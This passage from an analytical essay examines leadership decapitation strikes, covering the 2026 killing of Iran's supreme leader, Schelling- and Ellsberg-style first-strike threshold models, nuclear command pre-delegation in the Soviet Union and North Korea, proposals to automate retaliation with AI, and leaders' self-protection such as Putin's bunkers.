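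The regime's survival was unsurprising. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that most regimes outlast an autocrat who dies naturally. War puts far more strain on a regime, but Iran had a succession rule and a powerful military with much to lose. The regime's survival for nine months is therefore only modest evidence that the killings made it stronger.

Trump, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, called on Iranians to overthrow the government. Some Iranians celebrated Khamenei's death in the streets, but no mass protests had followed by late March, and no uprising had toppled the government by December. Iranians had good reasons to stay home. The authorities had killed thousands of protesters in the most recent uprising, and Citrinowicz pointed out that Iran, unlike in 1979, had no organized opposition that could take advantage of the disarray.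 Trump had also told people to stay indoors until the bombing stopped, and it lasted more than five weeks.

The government did not think the danger had passed. In late April the security council met to discuss a possible return of the protests, according to Iran International's *Iran's top security council holds meeting over fears of renewed protests* (2026). Iran International is based abroad and relied on unnamed sources, but the report is plausible because the economy was in poor shape. The strikes failed to start a revolt, but they may have left the government more vulnerable to a future one.

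### Who replaced the dead

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since the strike that wounded him. Azizi (2026), an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, writes in *Tehran Games* that he avoids even audio and video, and communicates through written messages and deputies. This makes it hard to tell how much power he has. In *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026), former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures said that the Guards might now dominate the main decisions. But American officials thought Khamenei was shaping those decisions (Stephen N R, in *Iran's invisible leader*), and Azizi describes him as consolidating his position.

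Both views could be right. Pourostad finds in *Treća Islamska Republika* that power has become more decentralized since Ali Khamenei's death. Mojtaba appears to have the final say on some large questions, while men who rose through the Guards handle much of the rest. In August Mojtaba chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, to run the Supreme National Security Council. Ahmad Vahidi leads the Guards. Ghalibaf, the parliamentary speaker who took part in the talks with Washington, is also a former Guards commander.

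This dispersal complicates diplomacy. Xinhua reports that Qatar usually talks to Ghalibaf, Araghchi and Rezaei, while the United Arab Emirates has a channel to Vahidi. On December 3 Vice President JD Vance met officials from both Gulf states to make sure they were giving the Iranians the same message.

Some people had hoped the new leaders would be easier to deal with. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations recommended leaving the state's institutions in place under a "less ideological and more pragmatic" group of leaders. In late March Trump said he had already achieved regime change because the leaders were so different, and in mid-April he called them "very reasonable".

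The June memorandum is the best evidence for this view. Iran's new leaders signed it less than four months after the United States helped kill Ali Khamenei. In May, Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute had argued in *Real Iran Splits and the Myth of Division* (2026) that the ruling elite did not fundamentally disagree about the need to relieve the pressure on Iran if a credible opening appeared. But Khamenei's government also signed a nuclear agreement, in 2015, so signing the memorandum does not show that his successors are more moderate.

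Iran's terms became more ambitious. *60-day negotiation framework, seven conditions* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran wanted compensation for war damage, sovereignty over the strait, an end to sanctions and the closure of its nuclear file. On November 30 Rezaei, wearing his Guards uniform, told CNN that the strait would stay closed until Washington accepted Iran's seven conditions. He added that if the war resumed, American bases in Europe and data centers in the Gulf would be legitimate targets.

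Iran has also become less willing to negotiate over its nuclear policy. On December 7 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that Mojtaba had not given permission for any nuclear talks (Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026)). The June memorandum had scheduled such talks. The war has given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb, although refusing to negotiate does not mean that it is building one. Jon Alterman, writing for CSIS, recalls Iranian colleagues saying that Western powers have never attacked a country such as Pakistan or North Korea after it acquired nuclear weapons.

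Iran's tougher terms do not necessarily mean that its leaders are more hardline. Iran learned in March that it could close the strait and keep it closed against the US Navy, and a pragmatic leader with that leverage would probably demand more too. Appointments are better evidence that the leadership has changed. Larijani's old post went to a general from the Guards and then to Rezaei, whose rise Azizi links to hardliners close to Mojtaba.

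### The wider war

Forecasts differed most about retaliation. On the first day, Plitsas saw signs that Iran was trying to keep its response proportional, and Citrinowicz noted that its leaders had long preferred calibrated retaliation. In *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos*, Pape expected the killing to make escalation politically easier and to activate Iran's allies across the region.

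Pape was much closer to the truth. Hezbollah, which had stayed out of the 2025 war, joined this one within two days. Iran attacked Gulf energy facilities as well as bases, and the Houthis entered the war a month later. The fighting between Israel and Hezbollah killed more than 2,000 people before a truce in mid-April.

But the war may have widened for a different reason from the nationalism and martyrdom that Pape emphasized. Bocconi University's *Decapitation Without Collapse* suggests that the regime was fighting for its survival and spread the war to make it expensive for the United States. If anger over Khamenei's death drove the escalation, an attacker could have avoided much of it by sparing him. But if the regime escalated because it feared overthrow, sparing him would have helped only if the attacker had also given up on regime change.

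### What each side can claim

On the day the operation began, Michael Doran of the Hudson Institute made a careful case for it in *Donald Trump's Strategy of Decapitation* (2026). He explained that the attackers wanted to break the Guards while reassuring the regular army, whose officers might then step forward, stabilize the country and negotiate. A source told him that a unified coalition would probably emerge when the fighting ended. Doran cited NATO's 78-day air campaign against Milosevic in 1999 as a precedent.

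No such coalition has taken power, and the war with Iran had lasted 280 days by December 5, including the months of ceasefire. But Doran had called the strategy high-risk, and he noted that Milosevic, unlike Iran, had little ability to escalate beyond his borders. He also said that if the Guards held together, the war could wind down to an inconclusive ceasefire that left the Islamic Republic badly weakened but still in power, which is roughly what happened in the spring of 2026.

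Supporters can also point out that Iran lost its air defenses early in the war, along with hundreds of experienced officials and part of its nuclear and military infrastructure. Alterman concedes that even a chaotic Iran might be an improvement for Israel, which expects to be in conflict with Iran for years. Hanania's argument for removing leaders and then leaving holds up less well, because nine months later the United States was still running a blockade and losing aircraft.

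Khamenei's death created an opportunity for change because he had defined Iran's foreign policy for more than 36 years, but he was 86 and ailing, so the opportunity would have come anyway. Alterman thinks the attack wasted it. If Khamenei had died in peacetime, the clerics might still have chosen his son, but they would have had more time, and the candidates who favored better relations with the West would not have had to make their case while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran.

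The critics' best evidence is the Post's finding in March that more militant subordinates had often replaced the leaders who were killed. In *Targeting Iran's leaders will create a more dangerous regime*, DePetris (2026) argued in November that the first weeks of the war had already tested the theory behind the latest proposal for strikes. Ariel Levite criticizes Israel's habit of killing leaders, the part of the war it did best, while its larger goals remained out of reach.

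Larijani's death probably made a compromise harder, because he had the experience and standing to persuade other conservatives to accept one. But on the day Khamenei died, he promised Israel and the United States an "unforgettable lesson," so nobody can be sure he would have used his influence for peace. Two other negotiators, Araghchi and Ghalibaf, survived, and Iran signed the June memorandum without Larijani. That agreement failed over control of the strait, on which he might have been just as stubborn.

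### What one case cannot show

The attackers killed Iran's leaders while also bombing its bases, nuclear sites and main oil export hub and calling for a revolution. Any of these actions could have led Iran to close the strait or appoint hardliners. Isolating the effect of the killings would require seeing the same war with Khamenei left alive.

The June 2025 war is the nearest available comparison, because Israel killed senior commanders then but not the supreme leader.

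| | June 2025 | February–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most senior person killed | The armed forces' chief of staff | The supreme leader |
| Main aim | Damage the nuclear and missile programs | The same, plus regime change |
| American role | Joined on the tenth day | Attacked from the first day |
| Hezbollah | Stayed out | Joined on the third day |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Closed by mid-March |
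| Time until a ceasefire | 12 days | 39 days |

Iran's response was far more extreme in the war that killed its supreme leader. Critics of leadership strikes would expect this, but the American role and the attackers' aims changed at the same time. A government that believes its enemies mean to destroy it has little reason to hold back, whether or not its leader is alive.

The case is also a poor test of the restraint argument, because Iran's leaders never had much reason to believe that good behavior would keep them safe. The June 2025 attack came two days before a scheduled round of negotiations, and the 2026 attack came a week after reports that Washington might accept a small enrichment program. Mojtaba Khamenei lost his father and his wife in an attack that also nearly killed him. If he refuses to compromise, it could be because threats to leaders do not work, or because nobody has given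 him a believable assurance.

Evidence from inside Iran could narrow the possibilities. If Iranian records showed that commanders had planned before February to close the strait in any large war, Khamenei's death would look less important. The killing would look like a much worse mistake if the records showed that he had resisted closing the strait and his successors reversed his decision.

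## Why fear of a leadership strike can make a state attack first

Iran did not strike first in June 2025 or February 2026, and each time it lost senior commanders in the opening hours. Another government might conclude that it should attack first, while its leaders are still alive to give the order.

### Schelling's burglar

Thomas Schelling worked on this problem for RAND in the late 1950s, when American strategists feared a Soviet surprise attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980). In it, a homeowner takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Either man might shoot only because he fears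 the other will shoot him in self-defense.

Schelling used a game to show that such fears do not reinforce each other until a slight suspicion becomes a strong one, at least between two calm, calculating players. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each player also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent for both, both still prefer to wait. If it rises above 50 percent for one of them, the other should try to attack first. The erratic player knows this, so he attacks too. The decision to attack depends on these underlying chances, and guesses about what the other side is thinking add nothing to the danger.

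The spiral returns when fear makes mistakes more likely. A nervous homeowner frightens the burglar, whose nervousness then frightens the homeowner. Schelling described a more mechanical version in warning systems. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A frightened government tells its crews to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance of a false alarm. This gives its enemy more to fear, so the enemy may do the same. An unwanted war can become more likely this way even if both governments act sensibly at every step.

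Leadership strikes probably make it harder to tell that an attack is coming. An invasion takes weeks of visible preparation, but the only sign of an attack on a president may be a few aircraft taking off or a bodyguard who stops answering his phone.

### A threshold for attacking first

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg worked out how sure a government would have to be of an enemy attack before it preferred to strike first. He called this level of certainty the "critical risk".

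Let P be the value of peace to a state, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. Let q be the chance that the enemy will attack if the state waits. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)P + qS, and striking is worth F. The state attacks when striking is worth more, which simplifies to:

q > (P − F)/(P − S)

The numerator is the loss from attacking an enemy who was not going to attack, and the denominator is the loss from waiting when the enemy does attack. The numbers below are invented.

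| | Ordinary rivals | Effective leadership strikes | Assured retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striking first (F) | −40 | −20 | −100 |
| Being struck first (S) | −100 | −150 | −110 |
| Attack if the chance of being attacked exceeds | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

Effective leadership strikes lower the threshold in two ways. An enemy without leaders hits back weakly, so a state that attacks first suffers less. That change alone would reduce the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20. Waiting also becomes more dangerous, because the state's own leaders may be killed, which alone would reduce the threshold from 0.40 to 0.27. With assured retaliation, both sides can still devastate each other after absorbing an attack, so going first prevents very little harm and a state would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming.

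Suppose a crisis raises a state's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked from 5 to 20 percent. An ordinary rival would wait, and so would a state that could count on being able to retaliate. A state that feared an effective leadership strike would attack first, even though it saw an 80 percent chance that its enemy would not attack.

The threshold also falls when peace gets worse, which Ellsberg thought could happen after a lost limited war or an uprising at home. If P drops from 0 to −15, the threshold for the state in the middle column falls from 0.13 to less than 0.04. A regime that is losing control may therefore react to much weaker signs of an attack.

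Ellsberg was especially wary of weapons that are useful only to the side that shoots first. His example was a proposal to put American missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet missiles could destroy them at the start of a war, so they would do little to deter a planned Soviet attack. But they would make an American first strike more effective, which would give the United States more reason to go first and the Soviet Union more reason to fear waiting. A force built to kill enemy leaders would have the same defect if it could not survive the enemy's opening attack.

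### What the threshold leaves out

Real governments have more than two choices. They can put forces on alert, move them, issue a warning or ask for talks, and some of these steps lower the danger while others raise it. Officials also don't know q. They have to estimate it from incomplete intelligence, and its true value depends partly on how much the enemy fears them.

The formula also treats the state as one person. A president may regard his own death as the worst possible outcome, while his generals may think the country could survive it quite well. A frightened president may want to fire first and his officers may refuse, or the reverse. F is also an average, so it doesn't show the risk that the first strike may miss.

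Past wars give some reason to think that these omissions make the model overstate the risk of a first attack. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Governments usually find reasons to wait. However, hardly any of the governments in these wars thought their enemy could kill their leaders in the first hour.

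### Killing the people who can order a nuclear strike

A large nuclear arsenal is much harder to destroy than the people and radios that control it. The political scientist John Steinbruner argued in a 1981 article, "Nuclear Decapitation", that fewer than 100 well-aimed Soviet warheads could wreck the American command system, although the United States had thousands of weapons. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman 2026) quotes his judgment that decapitation "is probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in nuclear war". Steinbruner was not recommending such an attack. A partly successful one could leave submarine and missile crews with live weapons and nobody able to order them to stop.

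In his 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, Paul Bracken argued that once forces were on high alert, the president would be more like a safety catch on many other triggers than like the trigger people usually imagine. Killing the president would then release the weapons instead of disabling them. Bracken also worried that the two superpowers' warning systems would react to each other's alerts, much as Europe's armies reacted to each other's mobilizations in 1914.

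Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American nuclear missiles, studied how this vulnerability affected war plans. He concluded that neither superpower could count on its command system to survive an attack, so both had come to rely on launching after a warning but before the enemy's warheads landed. Their leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

American officials understood the danger to themselves. On March 1, 1982, Ronald Reagan watched a White House exercise in which red dots marking Soviet strikes spread until they covered a map of the United States. According to Edelman, civilians in the Pentagon were at the same time pressing for war plans that put more emphasis on striking Soviet nuclear forces, command networks and political leaders. Soviet officials therefore also had reason to fear an attack on their leadership.

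Edelman thinks this fear should return, because Russia and China have tested anti-satellite weapons and could blind the satellites that would warn of an attack. He grants that having such weapons does not prove that either country plans to use them this way. He also cites a 2025 study in which James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, considers the threat to American command systems manageable.

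A nuclear command system has to make sure that weapons always work when the leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". Requiring a code from the president stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer if the president dies before sending the code.

Suppose, for illustration, that one leader holds the authority to launch, with a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and a 1 percent chance of ordering a mistaken launch during a crisis. If ten officers each hold that authority and face the same odds independently, the chance that at least one survives rises to 99.9 percent, but the chance that at least one launches by mistake rises to almost 10 percent. Fear of a leadership strike pushes a government to spread launch authority among more people.

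### Orders that outlive the leader

Taiwan's plan for units to fight on without orders is a form of pre-delegation, an old practice that has extended even to nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. Eisenhower's instructions covered attacks that left commanders no time or no way to reach him.

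Schelling points out that even a conscientious officer with such instructions may not make the decision a president would have reached with advisers. The officer may also misunderstand what has happened. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of touch with Moscow when American ships dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. According to one crew member, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to ready his nuclear torpedo, until another senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

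The danger of delegated authority depends heavily on what event activates it. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that in the 1991 Gulf War their missile units had authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. If that account is right, the American bombing of leadership sites in the city did not meet the condition. An order that took effect whenever Saddam was out of contact could have been catastrophic, because he spent the war in hiding with many of his communications cut.

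The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system in the 1980s, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". It worked in stages:

1. In a crisis, someone had to switch it on.
2. A network of sensors then looked for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors found them, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it assumed that the leaders were dead and passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.
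5. The officer could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter therefore left the last decision to a human, at least as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it. Some of the people who worked on it saw it as a safeguard against launching too hastily. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and he died. In Ellsberg's model, Perimeter made S less bad and so raised the threshold for firing first.

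But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and Blair brought it to wide public attention only in 1993. The system might have calmed Soviet leaders, but it could not deter an American planner who did not know about it and could still have believed that killing the Politburo would prevent retaliation. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

### Korea, where both sides have announced their plans

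South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has openly threatened to kill the leaders of nuclear-armed North Korea. After the North's fifth nuclear test in September 2016, Seoul announced Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to attack the North's leadership with missiles and special forces if the North uses nuclear weapons. A second plan, Kill Chain, is meant to destroy the North's missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent, and missile defenses are supposed to stop the rest. In 2024 the South Korean military paraded the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a reported eight-ton warhead for reaching deep bunkers.

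The retaliation plan is supposed to threaten Kim Jong Un only if he uses nuclear weapons, which is the clear condition the restraint argument needs. But a missile able to kill him after a nuclear attack could also kill him before one. He might believe what Seoul says about retaliation and still worry that it would use the same missiles early, as part of Kill Chain.

North Korea responded to this danger in a law of September 2022. One provision orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. Another allows the use of nuclear weapons if an attack on the leadership, even a conventional one, has begun or seems imminent.

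These provisions have opposite effects on stability. Automatic retaliation makes killing Kim less attractive, so it gives Seoul and Washington a reason to wait. Permission to fire before an expected attack makes waiting more dangerous for them, because a mistaken report in Pyongyang could start a nuclear war. Kill Chain likewise makes waiting more dangerous for Kim, since both Koreas have announced that they may fire first if they think the other is about to attack.

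The same law gives Kim all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, and the simplest reading of "automatically" is that officers have orders to follow if he dies, not that a computer would launch the weapons. A dictator has good reason to dislike such orders, since a colonel who can launch without him could also threaten him. Kim may have announced a delegation that he has not made. That bluff could appeal to him because foreigners cannot check it and it avoids the risk of accidental launch that real delegation would bring.

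### Whether conventional missiles can deter Pyongyang

The political scientists Ian Bowers and Henrik Stålhane Hiim defended part of South Korea's approach in the winter 2020–21 issue of *International Security*. They argued that a country without nuclear weapons can help deter a nuclear-armed neighbor by threatening its weapons and leaders with accurate conventional missiles. South Korea would then not have to depend entirely on an American president's willingness to risk a nuclear attack on the United States. They also recognized that the strategy could make a crisis less stable and make North Korea even less willing to disarm.

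Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda, who study North Korea's nuclear strategy, have warned that fear of a leadership strike could lead Kim to use nuclear weapons early or loosen his control over them. South Korean missiles add to that fear because they are minutes away and Seoul could launch them without Washington's agreement, so Kim has to worry about a second government's decision to strike. Supporters of the South's plan can answer that the missiles add little because American forces could already kill him, but this is only partly convincing.

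The threshold suggests that the danger would be greatest in a war that was already going badly for North Korea. In peacetime, a North Korean nuclear attack would almost certainly bring the destruction of Kim's regime. If F is −95 and S is −100, Kim would have to be 95 percent sure of an attack on himself before he struck. But in such a war, he might hope that a few nuclear explosions at South Korean ports and airfields would frighten the Americans into stopping. If that hope raised F to −60, the threshold would fall to 60 percent, and with allied aircraft already over Pyongyang, he might put the chance of an attack on himself well above that.

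*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) reports that North Korean forces regularly simulate nuclear strikes on ports, airbases and command posts in the South. It cites estimates that the North has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and could make enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy in one attack, which should make an American or South Korean first strike less tempting. But many of the new weapons are short-range missiles for battlefield use. They would probably be kept near the fighting, where they would be easier to destroy and their crews might lose contact with Pyongyang.

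The absence of war since 2016 does not show whether the South's threat works. North Korea did not use nuclear weapons in the ten years before the threat either, and the South's alliance with the United States deterred it throughout. The growth of the North's arsenal does not prove that the threat backfired, because Kim would have wanted more weapons anyway.

### Pyongyang after Caracas and Tehran

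The capture of Maduro and the killing of Khamenei gave Kim Jong Un fresh evidence of what the United States was willing to do. EurAsian Times' *Maduro Gone, Khamenei Killed* (2026) quotes Go Myong-hyun, an analyst at a research institute in Seoul, who said that for a regime built to protect its leader, the threat now felt "much more real in Pyongyang". Go's view is a reasonable guess from outside North Korea, but it is not evidence of what Kim thinks.

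On March 23, 2026, just over three weeks after Khamenei's death, North Korea's parliament amended the constitution. The government put the full text online in November, confirming earlier reports that the amendments increased Kim's authority (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole 2026) lists his stronger authority over the nuclear forces among the main changes. Han writes that the revision put nuclear command procedures into the country's supreme law, and interprets this as a long-term commitment to keeping the weapons.

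Most of the policy in the amendment predates the strike on Tehran, although the timing fits a response to it. The law on automatic retaliation dates from 2022, and Kim declared the two Koreas separate, hostile states at the end of 2023. The events of 2026 more likely confirmed what he already believed than prompted the policy. He could easily conclude that Maduro and Khamenei fell because they had no nuclear weapons, and nothing that happened in either country would give him a reason to surrender his own.

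The new constitution also seems to concentrate power in Kim. Its preamble commits the state to conduct all its affairs according to the leader's "ideas and intentions", in the translation by Pyongyang Examiner (2026), *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*. Concentrated power makes killing him look more worthwhile to an enemy, which is presumably why he also wants everyone to believe that the missiles would be launched even if he were killed.

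South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has tried to reassure the North. Cole reports that Lee has ruled out absorbing it and that in August 2026 he called for talks on a peace regime to replace the 1953 armistice. Kim has reason to doubt such promises, since Lee cannot speak for the United States or for the next South Korean president. North Korea's constitution is not uniformly belligerent either. One South Korean news organization thought its wording on territory might be meant to avoid openly hostile language and leave the disputed sea border undefined.

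### Whether machines would remove the reason to kill leaders

An attacker gains less by killing a leader if retaliation is certain to follow. Wu (2026), in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, argues that AI could make retaliation certain by carrying out orders that a government had approved in advance. People would still decide what should trigger retaliation, but they would do so before the crisis, so killing them during it would not stop the retaliation. Wu calls this condition "decapitation irrelevance".

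Delegating the authority to retaliate can deter a strike on a leader. Suppose the attacker gains 50 from killing the leader and loses 100 if the other state retaliates. If the leader's death leaves only a 40 percent chance of retaliation, the attacker expects a net gain of 10. Delegation that raises the chance to 95 percent turns this into an expected loss of 45.

Wu presents this as a theoretical argument and limits it to enemies whose retaliation would do serious harm. That limit matters because Israel and the United States attacked Iran's leaders even though Iran had delegated missile launches to regional commanders. They were prepared to absorb conventional missiles. The attacker also has to know about the system and believe that it works, which would have been a problem for Perimeter.

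The larger problem is that the machine would have no clear signal that a conventional missile had killed the leader. Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions, which are hard to confuse with anything else. A leader's death in a conventional strike might look like a power failure, a jammed radio, a coup or an evening when he had put away his phone to avoid being tracked.

Suppose that on any night of a crisis there is a 1 percent chance of a real strike that silences the leader, and a 3 percent chance that he falls silent for some harmless reason when there has been no strike. If contact is lost, the chance that someone has attacked him is only about 25 percent:

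0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 0.25

A machine that retaliated whenever the leader went silent would be wrong about three times out of four. Also requiring evidence of a nuclear explosion would prevent nearly all of these mistakes, but the machine would not respond to the conventional strike that the leader feared.

People have caught errors that an automatic system might have acted on. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Better software could also prevent false alarms by comparing more data than any officer could. But there has never been a nuclear war, so there is no data from one to train the software on, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that people tend to trust computers too much. They describe VRYAN, a Soviet program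 that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it information that mostly confirmed their suspicions, and it contributed to a war scare in 1983.

If a government automates its retaliation to feel safer, an enemy might also attack the software, so automation could create a new reason to strike first. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officials, officers and academics, many teams that could hack the other side's nuclear command chose to do it. In one version, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

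Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automated threats are more believable. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and had threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft. Some read that President Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would. Those who read about the computer thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely. But 117 members of Parliament given a similar scenario saw almost no difference, putting the likelihood at 39.1 percent for the computer and 38.5 percent for Putin. They were still about nine points less willing to defy the automated threat than Putin's, perhaps because nobody can bargain with a computer.

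These results modestly support Wu's argument, but they come from a different situation, in which an imaginary Russia used a nuclear threat to protect a conquest, not Putin's life. The results also show how automation could encourage aggression, since a ruler who felt protected by an automatic arsenal might be more willing to invade his neighbors. Such a system would also weaken the restraint argument, because the threat to kill an aggressive leader would be much less credible.

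Whether automatic retaliation reduces the total risk of war depends on how much it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack and how much it raises the chance of an accidental war, and nobody knows either number. Suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance each year of a deliberate attack on its leaders, and automatic retaliation cuts that to 0.2 percent. If the system adds a 0.1 percent yearly chance of accidental war, the chance of an attack or accidental war over 30 years falls from 26 percent to about 9 percent. If it adds a 1 percent yearly chance, the 30-year chance rises to about 30 percent. A government can test parts of the system, but it cannot test the whole system in a real crisis.

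A state can get much of the same protection without automating retaliation. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) called for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning. Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea with a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens only after a series of checks suggests that the government is gone. Killing the prime minister would not prevent retaliation, and the captain has time to find out what happened. North Korea would find this arrangement much harder because its submarines are few and easier to hunt. Britain, France, China and the United States have all committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

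In his original paper, Schelling compared two wary enemies to business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because neither can relax without it. By that reasoning, Seoul and Washington would be safer if Kim had reliable warning radars and could always reach his missile crews, even though his radars and communications would be among their air forces' first targets in a war.

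## How leaders protect themselves, and what happens when many states can strike

A leader who fears a strike can also make himself harder to find. This is less dangerous to other countries than attacking first or automating retaliation, but it makes governing and negotiating harder.

### Putin's bunkers

Vladimir Putin's precautions are unusually well documented. In May 2026 an independent Russian outlet published a leaked report by an EU country's intelligence service, under the title *Vladimir Putin Fears an Assassination Attempt and a Coup* (IStories, 2026). According to the report, Putin and his family had stopped using their usual residences near Moscow and at Valdai in the northwest. He sometimes worked for weeks in renovated bunkers, particularly in the southern Krasnodar region, while Russian media showed prerecorded footage. It also said that he had visited no military sites in 2026,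 after frequent visits the year before. People working near him could not carry mobile phones or take public transport, and his guards had installed surveillance systems in the homes of his cooks and photographers.

The leaked report came from a European intelligence service, which has reasons to portray Putin as frightened and isolated. It also linked Sergei Shoigu, a former defense minister, to a possible coup. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, considers this highly improbable in *Rising tensions within Russia's ruling elite* (2026), but finds the account of tighter security credible. Some retellings went further than the leaked text. For example, ISW, an American research group, reported in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 4, 2026* that Putin spends most of his time underground.

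Putin worries about attackers at home as well as abroad. The leaked report describes a fear that members of Russia's own elite would use a drone to kill him. i24NEWS's *Russia tightens Putin security amid assassination fears* reports that people who spoke to the Financial Times also mentioned the American capture of Maduro and Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields. Both accounts date the sharpest concern from March 2026, just after Khamenei's death, but neither gives his death as a cause.

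Putin still travels. When he attended an economic forum in Vladivostok in September 2026, observers spotted a pickup truck with an anti-aircraft machine gun in his motorcade, according to 15min's *Putino baimė ima viršų*.

The Financial Times reported that Putin had become more detached from civilian affairs. An earlier period of isolation may have had worse consequences. Marginedas (2026), in *Putin reforça la seva seguretat davant la gosadia ucraïnesa*, recalls that Putin cut himself off during the pandemic, so only a few people could influence his decision to invade Ukraine. Nobody knows whether wider advice would have changed his mind. But if isolation helps cause wars, threatening leaders with strikes could encourage the aggression it is meant to deter, because leaders would isolate themselves for safety.

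### What each precaution costs

Avoiding phones is an obvious defense against an enemy who tracks them. According to Money.pl's *Putin znika z Moskwy. Ma rządzić krajem z bunkra* (2026), independent Russian media reported that the Kremlin had banned even watches. But the alternatives to phones can also be dangerous. In 2024 Hezbollah told its members to give up their smartphones, and many carried pagers instead. Israel had secretly put explosives in the pagers and detonated thousands of them that September. Older methods are slow even when they are safe, and a commander who relies on couriers may get an order to cease fire hours late.

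Hiding can also prevent a deal. During the June 2025 war, Trump and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, tried to arrange a meeting in Istanbul between American and Iranian officials. Axios reported that Iran's president and foreign minister needed Khamenei's approval but could not reach him, because he was hiding from Israeli assassins. The meeting never took place, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites a few days later.

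Meeting in person carries its own risk. In the same war, an Israeli strike on a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council injured the president, Masoud Pezeshkian. Meeting online probably saved many of the clerics who chose Khamenei's successor. But hackers can listen in on an online meeting, and the participants cannot easily take a rival aside to work out a compromise.

Some leaders prepare for their deaths by naming deputies. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that Khamenei had picked three clerics as possible successors and chosen replacements for his military commanders. A named deputy can take over quickly, but he also becomes a target. Israel killed Gholam Ali Rashid, who ran Iran's wartime military headquarters, on June 13 and said it had killed his replacement, Ali Shadmani, four days later. Iran then kept the next commander's name secret. Secrecy may have protected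 him, but officers who don't know their commander's name have more trouble telling a real order from a fake one.

Dispersed command lets forces keep fighting, as Iran's regional commanders did in 2026, but it weakens the leader's control over them. It also makes an attack harder for the other side to interpret, as with the alleged drone attack on a ship that June.

A hidden leader may also have to prove that he is alive and able to govern. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke and disappeared from public view. His government released a New Year's video in which he looked so stiff that some Gabonese called it a fake. A week later a group of soldiers attempted a coup and cited the speech as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Forensic tests later found no sign of manipulation, but the video had failed to reassure people because they knew it could have been faked.

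Such doubts should become more common, since even small groups can now make convincing fake videos, as *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out. The written messages that Mojtaba Khamenei relies on are even easier to fake. The best proof of life may be a meeting with a foreign visitor whom both sides trust, but a scheduled meeting also gives an attacker an opportunity to strike. On the second day of Russia's invasion in 2022, Volodymyr Zelensky risked exposure by filming himself outdoors in central Kyiv with his closest aides to show that the government had not fled.

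### Generals and presidents in the war over Ukraine

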